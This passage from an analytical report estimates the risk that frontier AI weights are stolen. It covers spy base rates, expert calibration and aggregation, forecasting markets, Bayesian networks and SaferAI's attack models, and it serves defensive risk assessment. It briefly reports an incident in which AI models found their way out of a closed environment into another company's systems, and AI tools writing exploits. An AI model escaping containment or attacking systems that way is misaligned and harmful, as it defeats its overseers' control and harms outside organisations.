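The half-percent figure depends almost entirely on the denominator. Half a percent of 1,000 is five people, and historians can name about that many Soviet sources, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. But another, David Greenglass, was a machinist who would hardly rank among the thousand most important employees. Dividing the same five by the roughly 130,000 people who worked on the project at its peak gives a rate of 0.004%, and the chance of at least one spy among 200 people falls below 1%. That denominator is too large, because most of those workers built or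 ran factories and knew little. The right denominator is the number of people with access to something worth stealing, which is hard to reconstruct after eighty years.

The rate at Twitter falls in between. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former employees with spying on users for Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015, when the company had about 3,900 staff. That is a rate of 0.05%, which implies about a 10% chance of at least one spy among 200 employees. Choosing a company where investigators found spies biases this estimate upwards, but they may have missed others, which would bias it downwards. One Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, was not publicly identified until 2019.

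These percentages describe how many spies are in place, not how many thefts happen in a year. A spy who stays for four years could pass on secrets every week, or could wait and copy the weights once. Many employees with access to valuable ideas cannot copy weights. The 63% is therefore much more relevant to the loss of secrets than to the annual probability of weight theft, and an analyst also has to estimate what a compromised employee could take.

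### Whether past rates still hold

Base rates are reliable only if the future resembles the past, and AI is changing both attack and defence. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a September 2026 report on operations that Anthropic had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. If small groups can now do what only states could, the reference class should include more attackers, and states can run more operations with the same staff. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence in one respect, because the models found their own way out of a closed environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI warns in its report that attackers may adopt similar groups of agents.

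AI companies are also changing how they defend themselves. OpenAI used its own models to analyse the hidden recorder and work out who had planted it. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. This hiring is ambiguous evidence, because it should lower the chance that an operation succeeds but presumably also means that Anthropic thinks the threat has grown.

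The effect of a trend on the estimate can be calculated. Return to the four illustrative developers with five years each and no known theft, and suppose that the rate has doubled every year. The earlier years were then much safer than the present, so they contain less evidence about it. Measured at this year's rate r, the total expected number of thefts is:

4 × (r/16 + r/8 + r/4 + r/2 + r) = 7.75r

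If the rate of theft has doubled every year, the 20 developer-years without a known theft are equivalent to only 7.75 at this year's rate. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 39% for this year and 77% for next year, even if every theft becomes public. If the rate has instead halved every year because defences improved faster than attacks, the same record is equivalent to 124 developer-years, and the bound for this year is 2.4%.

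Nobody has the data to choose between these trends, because a rate can't be measured from a count of zero. An analyst could instead use only the last two years, reasoning that earlier attackers lacked comparable tools. That leaves eight developer-years and an upper bound of 37.5%, before any allowance for hidden thefts or slow discovery. Slow discovery is a bigger problem over this shorter period, since recent thefts are the least likely to have been discovered yet.

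AI is most likely to affect the number and speed of state operations. The most capable states could already find unknown flaws and recruit insiders, so AI may raise their chance of success less than it raises a criminal gang's. This is a reason to be more cautious about reusing an old attack rate (λ) than an old success probability (p) when the attacker is a leading state, and to distrust both for other attackers.

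## Calibrated expert estimates of rare intrusions

When there are too few past cases to estimate a rate, analysts ask experts for probabilities. An expert might say that a state operation has a 10% chance of success, the illustrative figure in the running example. Analysts can't tell from one outcome whether that number is right, but with a long record of the expert's estimates they can check whether those are generally reliable. An expert is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur.

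### Training and scoring

Douglas Hubbard trains people by asking them general-knowledge questions. For each one, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Most beginners find that far fewer than 90% of their ranges contain it, and learn to give wider ones.

Hubbard's equivalent-bet test works even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range for the number of state operations a developer will face this year. The expert then chooses between an imaginary bet that pays $1,000 if the true number is inside the range and one that pays $1,000 if a wheel lands on a section covering 90% of its face. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range, while one who prefers the range should narrow it. For a single probability of 10%, the expert compares betting on the event with betting on drawing one of 10 marked balls from a bag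 of 100. The test only makes the number match the expert's belief, which may still be wrong.

The Brier score measures accuracy once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one of ten developers suffers a theft. A forecaster who gave each developer a 10% chance scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.090. A forecaster who gave each a 1% chance scores only slightly worse, at (0.99² + 9 × 0.01²) / 10 = 0.098.

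The Brier score is a weak test of forecasts of rare events. When the true chance is p, a forecaster who says f receives an average penalty (f − p)² higher than one who says p. Saying 10% when the truth is 1% adds 0.0081, less than the 0.01 added by giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads, although the first error overstates the expected number of thefts tenfold. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, penalizes the tenfold error more, adding an average of 0.071, compared with 0.020 for the coin. Both scores need many outcomes to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

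### Combining several experts

The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, collects expert estimates in rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how experts first answer alone and give their reasons, then revise their answers after a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to dominate, but a three-round study typically takes three to four months. A US assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

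The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant. Experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The discussion is meant to show where experts have interpreted the question differently, not to produce consensus. The organiser then combines the final answers mathematically.

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

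calibration score = Pr(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. A second score, called the information score, rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser can give zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

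Suppose 20 answers fall in one expert's four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, which gives a calibration score of 1. A more confident expert gives narrower ranges, and the answers fall in the four intervals 5, 5, 5 and 5 times. Half of the answers are outside this expert's 90% ranges, so the score is about 0.0001. The narrower ranges can't make up for a calibration score several thousand times lower, so the second expert has practically no influence.

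Without seed questions, the organiser has to choose a formula. Suppose three experts put the chance that an operation succeeds at 1%, 10% and 60% (illustrative figures). The arithmetic mean is:

(0.01 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 3 = 23.7%

The alternative is to average the odds, p / (1 − p), which are 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(0.0101 × 0.111 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.119

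Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.119 / 1.119 = 10.6%, less than half the arithmetic mean. If the lowest expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, to 23.3%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 2.5%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and the analyst doesn't know which. The geometric mean is better if all three estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. A commenter on Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* called the geometric mean of odds a good default for forecasters with equal skill and information, but acknowledged a number of exceptions and noted objections from the philosopher Toby Ord. For state attacks, it is doubtful that the experts have equal information, because one may have seen classified evidence that the others haven't.

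The result also depends on whether the experts' values of p are averaged before or after conversion to annual probabilities. With the illustrative four operations a year, an average p of 23.7% gives an annual probability of theft of 61%. Converting each expert's p first gives annual probabilities of 4%, 33% and 91%, which average 43%. The 43% is correct if the experts disagree about a fixed weakness in the developer's defences, because the same expert's p then applies to all four operations.

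### Two surveys about AI-assisted attacks

The closest published studies concern attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI developers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a crime group develop and deploy malware inside a large company. They told the experts that the chance of success without a model was 25%, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study.

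The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest of the five and 5.5 hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the crime group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its model could solve. They followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes per task.

Of 20 people invited, seven answered everything, and the researchers excluded two of those for misunderstanding the question. The remaining estimates of the chance were 30 to 35% with 2024 models and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the higher range is probably more relevant now.

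The experts worked in two groups, whose final estimates were far apart. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable model. The other thought that solving puzzles meant little because real malware development is less tidy. More puzzle results would not settle that disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the real task more directly. The experts also asked what defences the victim had and how long the criminals could take. A definition of weight theft has to state both as well.

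GovAI, a research organisation, ran a larger pilot survey on worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. The survey, reported in Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), covered worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. The first wave had 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The second wave had 4 experts and 13 superforecasters.

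Respondents estimated the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, then estimated it again assuming that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write exploits powerful enough for such a worm. The experts' median rose from about 12% to 41% and the superforecasters' from about 5% to 15%. Both groups expected the risk to roughly triple, but the experts' medians were more than twice the superforecasters'. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody will be able to score the second set because the assumption was hypothetical.

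### Polls and markets on weight theft

Dean drew on two polls of security professionals for the AI 2027 forecast. At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state will most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, and the probability could be quite different. The poll result would be the same whether those 21 people put the chance at 55% or 95%. If the neutral respondents meant 50% and the two who disagreed meant 20%, the average would be 52% in the first case and 83% in the second. Spread over five years and four equally exposed companies, these averages imply roughly 4 to 8% a year for each company. These conversions are illustrative, but the resulting rates are far below the running example's invented 33% and close to the 4.7% base rate for state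 intrusions that take internal data or code from large technology firms. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

In the second poll, in January 2025, ten people gave actual probabilities. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include a spy or a coerced employee, even after screening. That implies that about 0.36% of such people are compromised, somewhat less than the 0.5 to 1% that Dean assumes. They also gave an average chance of 46.9% that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. The decimal in that figure means little, since one person changing an answer by ten points would move the average by one point.

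Few people on forecasting sites have made predictions on the subject. The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier...*, which asks about any theft or leak before 2030, had six forecasters in December 2024. The later question about the Hugging Face incident had 14.

Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) drew more forecasters and has already resolved. Its 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would release that one model by 2023. It didn't happen, and the forecast earned an almost perfect Brier score. But Meta's LLaMA leaked only about two months after the deadline, so a good forecast about one model was little guide to the risk across the industry.

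Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a higher figure. Its market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* stood at 41% in May 2026. It resolves as yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack probably took its weights. If companies disclose one theft in five, as in the earlier illustration, a 41% chance of a disclosure implies an average of 2.6 thefts in about seven months, which is hard to believe. Comments attached to two automated trades gave lower estimates of 18% and about 25%, because a theft has to succeed, be of weights and then become public. One of those trades, for only 78 units of play money, moved the price from 43% to 40%, so the price is weak evidence. Another Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a...*, stood at 50% with apparently three traders.

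### One overall question or many small ones

An analyst can ask experts for the annual probability of theft directly, or ask about each step of an attack and calculate the total. In an online exchange, Krys, a co-author of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, defended asking about each step because experts in his group's workshops had said that narrow questions were easier to reason about. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the organiser can't tell whether their estimates differ because they disagree about the risk or because they interpreted the question differently. Separate estimates for each step also show where the risk comes from, so a developer can see which defence to improve.

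His critic replied that if experts agree on every small question but not on the total, they disagree about how to combine the parts, and the organiser's formula hides that disagreement. A formula may also leave out something an expert would include in a direct answer, such as more attackers appearing once an attack proves profitable, or defenders responding to their losses.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make the total too low, a problem that a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised as the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose, for illustration, that a theft takes six steps, each with an 80% chance of success given the steps before it. The total is 26%. An expert who cautiously estimates 70% for each step gets 12%, less than half the correct answer. Experts may also forget that an attacker who has completed five steps is probably skilled,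 which makes the sixth more likely to succeed.

The experimental evidence on splitting questions into parts is mixed. Krys cites supporting research from 1988 and the 1990s, but grants that this research may not apply to this kind of model and that errors in combining the answers could cancel the benefit. Halstead and Righetti cite some studies in which splitting improved accuracy and others in which simple models matched or beat complex ones, especially with sparse data.

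Halstead and Righetti's own survey used both a simple model and direct questions. The two methods gave roughly similar estimates of how much AI would add to the risk, although respondents disagreed considerably about which attackers would cause it. But two direct questions gave very different estimates of expected damage. The answers on $10 billion attacks implied expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the median expert. When respondents spread their probability over ranges of total damage, the median expert's figure was about $15 billion, compared with a historical average of around $1 billion. The second question also covered smaller attacks, but Halstead and Righetti expected those to add little and found the result implausible.

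The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to damage in the highest range, between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion a year to the expected damage. So asking experts directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of judging tiny probabilities.

It is sensible to ask experts both for the annual probability of theft and for the number of operations they expect and each one's chance of success, then investigate any gap. As an illustration, an expert might put the annual probability at 10% but also expect four independent operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success. The second answer implies an annual probability of about 34%, so the expert has to decide which number to change.

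### Errors at low probabilities

People tend to estimate a lower probability for an event when they split it into steps, and a higher one when they split it into alternative causes. Psychologists call the second effect unpacking. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%.

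Many people treat 1% as the smallest number worth writing down, even when they mean one in a thousand. This could greatly inflate estimates of weight theft, because RAND lists 38 methods of attack. For illustration, if an expert gave each method a 1% chance of causing a theft this year, the total would be 32%, assuming the methods were independent. At 0.1% each, it would be 4%.

A short list, by contrast, can lead people to underestimate the causes it omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several major causes, the share that people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. An expert with an incomplete list of routes to the weights will probably make the same mistake.

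Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the Cybench study, the experts had seen the 25% baseline, and all seven final answers for the easiest task were between 25.5% and 30%, including one from an expert who had first said 75%. The experts may have anchored on the baseline or reasonably judged that an easy task adds little to it, and the results don't show which. The tasks also came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt pulled to raise their estimate each time. Halstead and Righetti kept their own estimates from respondents to avoid anchoring them, but later concluded that sharing the full analysis would have been better.

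Agreement can also mislead when experts rely on the same sources. If any two experts' errors have correlation r, then n experts count as only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, ten experts count as 1.8 and a hundred as just under 2.

Published estimates in this field share sources and people. Asher Brass, Omer Nevo and Jessica Wang took part in the Cybench workshop and also advised on GovAI's worm study, and Brass co-wrote RAND's study of algorithmic secrets. Some of GovAI's respondents had commented on drafts of the analysis they were helping to test. One automated trade on Manifold cited the AI 2027 security forecast, which rests partly on the workshop polls. Treating the polls, the forecast and the market as three separate pieces of evidence would therefore count some of the same opinions more than once.

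### Language models as experts

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with language models. They gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and former intelligence officer, and used another instance to summarise the arguments between rounds. Such a panel is cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

Nobody can check a model's estimate of an unobservable probability, so the researchers first had the panels predict something verifiable: how well AI agents had done on three hacking benchmarks, given the results of other agents. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed by about five percentage points on average. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, which suggests that the panels were using knowledge of the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

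The panels' stated uncertainty was much less reliable. Their ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. An analyst who put such ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation would get too narrow a range of results.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench mapping study. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same group's by 12.8 points and were mostly higher. GPT-5.1's agreement with one group is modest support for its estimates, since the other group disagrees with both.

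Giving one model different roles produced little independence. On questions from SaferAI's nine-expert ransomware study, estimates from five roles played by one model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after discussion. Estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points, and discussion barely reduced that difference. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so a panel should include several models.

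The simulated experts' written reasoning can also expose a badly worded question. One question asked only for the ransom payment, but most of them multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay. Clearer wording brought GPT-5.1's estimate to within 6% of the human median. Asking human experts again would have meant reconvening them.

### State attacks and classified knowledge

Forecasters improve through feedback, but they get very little on thefts by states. Someone who tests company networks for a living sees dozens of attempts succeed or fail, so their judgement about ordinary criminals has been corrected many times. An expert on state operations against AI developers may wait years for one confirmed case and never hear about the others.

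People who have learned to widen their ranges by training on general knowledge tend to widen them on new subjects too, but the training can't supply missing facts. Halstead and Righetti say that judging modern defences against future worms depends on knowing the frontier of offensive techniques, which is hard without access to classified information. Estimating p for an operation by a leading intelligence agency is hard for the same reason.

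Their survey also offers early evidence that forecasters can underestimate progress in fast-moving subjects. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful exploits. The median expert said the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster said around 2029 or 2030. Then, in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative and can't rule out that an unrestricted model of this kind already meets their definition of the capability. The superforecasters came closer than the experts, but their strong record on elections and wars didn't carry over to this question.

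Cooke's method could help if the seed questions resembled the real one. An organiser could ask how long intruders had been inside a company before discovery, then score the answers once the official investigation is published. Or the developer could hire a team to attempt a theft and ask the experts to predict how far it will get. Accurate predictions of the team's progress would be evidence of skill at estimating p for similar attackers, but not for attackers with tools the team has never seen. They would be very little evidence of skill at estimating λ, the number of operations a state will launch.

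Current or former intelligence staff may therefore be better placed to estimate λ, and people who know the developer's systems may be better placed to estimate p, ideally with advice from someone who has seen state tools in use. If secrecy prevents the intelligence staff from giving their reasons, the other experts can't challenge them, and the rounds of a Delphi study lose much of their value. A government could instead assemble a panel whose members all have clearance and publish only the resulting range, but outsiders would have to trust it without seeing the reasoning behind it.

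## Bayesian networks and controls that fail together

An analyst with good estimates of how often each control fails can still go badly wrong when combining those estimates. Suppose a developer protects its weights with three layers of security, and each layer fails against 10% of operations. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of operations would succeed. But if a single stolen administrator account opens all three, the chance of theft is much closer to the chance of stealing that account.

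### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plants have spare pumps and generators in case one fails, but a flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance error can disable all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Karl Fleming's beta-factor model, from the mid-1970s, splits each component's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. The chance that all n components fail is then approximately:

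βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

If each layer's failure probability Q is 10% and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause, the probability that all three layers fail is 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, or about 1.1%. That is about 11 times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three failure probabilities together.

In the running example, a developer faces four state operations a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Suppose it has one layer of security and adds two more of the same quality. All figures are illustrative.

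| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that one operation succeeds | Annual probability of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 100% | 10% | 33% |

With β at 10%, a fourth layer would reduce the chance of success only from 1.07% to 1.01%, because the shared cause alone contributes 1%. Keeping three layers and halving β would reduce it to 0.59%. The developer would therefore gain more from making its existing layers more independent than from adding another.

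The model is crude because it assumes that every shared cause defeats all the layers, while a stolen account might defeat only two of the three. Nuclear engineers have more detailed versions that allow for partial failures. They also have records of equipment that failed together, from which they often estimate β at between a few percent and about 10%. Those values may be far too low for weight theft, because they are based on accidental failures, whereas a spy deliberately looks for weaknesses that several controls share.

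### Why different products can still fail together

An obvious way to reduce β is to buy each layer from a different supplier. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases.

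Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Students working separately had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, such as special cases in the geometry.

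Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why this should happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

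The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers had no contact with each other.

The same reasoning applies to security controls, with attackers in place of inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of operations come from elite teams that beat each control 55% of the time, and the rest come from ordinary teams that beat each control 5% of the time. Each control fails against 10% of operations overall. Even if the controls have no parts in common, the chance of beating all three is:

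0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 1.7%

Beating a control is evidence that a team is elite. A team that has beaten one control therefore has a 33% chance of beating the second, and a team that has beaten two has a 52% chance of beating the third.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independence predicts, if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A developer might pair a cap on outgoing traffic, which hinders remote hackers, with searches at the data centre, which hinder insiders carrying drives. Two network filters from different suppliers would probably share more of their failures.

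### Shared causes at an AI developer

Some shared causes are visible in a company's system diagrams.

| Shared cause | How it can defeat several controls |
| --- | --- |
| One identity system | An attacker who can forge logins can impersonate both people in a two-person approval, and pass every re-authentication check |
| One cloud provider | A breach of the provider could expose the stored weights, the encryption keys and the activity logs |
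| Administrators with wide access | One person, or one stolen account, can raise the traffic cap and then delete the record of having done so |
| One widely used software component | A flaw in a logging or remote-access library affects every machine that runs it, including the security tools |

The Log4j flaw of 2021 was a common-cause failure because it was in a logging library that thousands of products contained. The faulty setting at Anthropic that switched off both the biological-weapons filters and their log was another common-cause failure.

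A second, separate identity system needs its own staff and updates, and it gives attackers another system to break into. It reduces the risk only if an attacker would need to defeat both systems.

### A network with four nodes

A Bayesian network represents shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain event, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Each node has a table that lists the event's probability for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents.

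The Bayesian network for one state operation against the developer in the running example has four nodes. Arrows run from control of the identity system to access and to monitoring failure, and from both of those to theft. The probabilities are again illustrative.

| Event | If | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker controls the identity system | (no parents) | 20% |
| The attacker gains access to the weights | The attacker controls the identity system | 80% |
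| | The identity system is intact | 10% |
| Monitoring fails | The attacker controls the identity system | 60% |
| | The identity system is intact | 5% |
| Theft | The attacker has access and monitoring fails | 100% |
| | Otherwise | 0% |

To find the chance of theft, the analyst adds up the two ways it can happen, with and without control of the identity system:

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.096 + 0.004 = 10%

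This is the success probability per operation in the running example. Overall, the attacker gains access in 24% of operations and monitoring fails in 16%. Multiplying those two figures gives 3.8%, but this ignores their common cause.

Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose the security team discovers that monitoring failed during an operation but knows nothing else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the attacker controlled the identity system is:

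(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%

The chance that the attacker gained access is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 62.5%. Since monitoring has failed, this is also the chance of theft, up from 10%. The failure of either monitoring or access is evidence about the other because they share a parent, even though no arrow joins them. If the team then confirmed that the identity system was intact, the chance of theft would fall back to 10%.

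An analyst has to distinguish between discovering that a control has failed and disabling it deliberately. If engineers switched monitoring off for maintenance during an operation, the chance of theft would be 24% rather than 62.5%, because their decision isn't evidence that an attacker controls the identity system.

An analyst can also use the network to compare improvements. Halving the chance that the attacker controls the identity system would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 5.3% per operation, and the annual probability from 33% to 19%. Moving monitoring to separate accounts would not protect the identity system, but if monitoring then failed 5% of the time whether or not the attacker controlled that system, the chance of theft would fall to 1.2% per operation, and the annual probability to 4.7%.

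These annual figures assume that each operation has an independent chance of taking over the identity system. A lasting weakness would be present for all four operations or for none. If there were a 20% chance that attackers controlled the identity system all year, the original network would give an annual probability of about 19%, not 33%. To model this, the analyst would connect a single identity-system node for the year to all four operations.

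### The network version of FAIR

Jiali Wang, Martin Neil and Norman Fenton rebuilt FAIR as a Bayesian network in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Implementing and Extending the FAIR Model* (2020). They objected that FAIR's original algorithms limited the choice of distributions, were hard to extend, and lost accuracy by interpolating between stored results.

Wang, Neil and Fenton turned the FAIR tree into a Bayesian network in which each factor is a node whose distribution depends on the factors below it. They compared the network with a direct Monte Carlo calculation of the same tree and got consistent results. Converting the tree to a network therefore doesn't change the estimate by itself, but it lets an analyst add causes and enter evidence. Their extended version adds the stages of an attack and a game-theoretic model of the attacker's choices.

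The ability to use evidence is especially helpful for estimating weight theft. Suppose the analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, with four operations a year (illustrative figures). After a year without theft, the chance that p is 18% falls from 50% to 35%, and the average p falls from 10% to 7.5%. If only one theft in five would be discovered, a year without a known theft lowers the average only to 9.5%. A standard FAIR simulation calculates results from inputs, so the analyst would have to make this correction separately.

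The analyst can also add a node for how much a state wants the model, with arrows to both the number of operations and their chance of success. The network then includes the dependence between motive and capability that the ordinary FAIR calculation leaves out.

### SaferAI's nine attack models

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published three papers in December 2025 on quantifying the risks of advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues review methods from other industries. They cite Leveson, who had worked on the software experiment, for the argument that safety is a property of a whole system, which nobody can establish by assessing its parts separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method:

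1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI ability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI of a given ability.
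6. Fit distributions to the answers and combine them in a Bayesian network by Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Its indicators are the Cybench puzzles and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for AI systems to find, exploit or patch.

| Attacker | Attack | Effect of 2025 AI on expected damage |
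| --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Increase |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Increase |
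| OC4 | Sabotage of a multi-state electricity utility | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage against a defence contractor | Decrease |

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine joined a Delphi study. They answered twice, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. The scenario has ten factors and the study used five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers would have required 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

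The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group average, as someone aware of being an outlier might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline.

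Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five security specialists, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and a human expert reviewed them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which also had human estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, its quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the increases in total damage implied by its estimates were sometimes less than a tenth of those implied by the human estimates. The increases in the other eight scenarios may therefore be too small.

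The two decreases are probably not real. The model's written reasoning was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which removed the high values and lowered the average. This matters here because the espionage scenario is the closest of the nine to weight theft. The AI being assessed also dates from October 2025, when the best system on BountyBench found 12.5% of the flaws, and models have improved greatly since. In a second setting, where AI solves every task in both tests, estimated damage was higher again.

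No single factor explained most of the increases across the scenarios. The researchers used logarithms to divide each increase among the factors, because the factors multiply. If, for example, AI doubled the running example's four operations to eight and raised their chance of success from 10% to 15%, expected thefts would triple from 0.4 to 1.2 a year, and the annual probability would rise from 33% to 70%. The number of operations would account for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the increase in expected thefts, and the chance of success would account for 37%.

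The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Murray and colleagues did run a small test of their review process. They gave an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot planted errors.

### What the SaferAI networks leave out

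In each SaferAI network, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. The probability is therefore a product in which each step depends on the earlier ones:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

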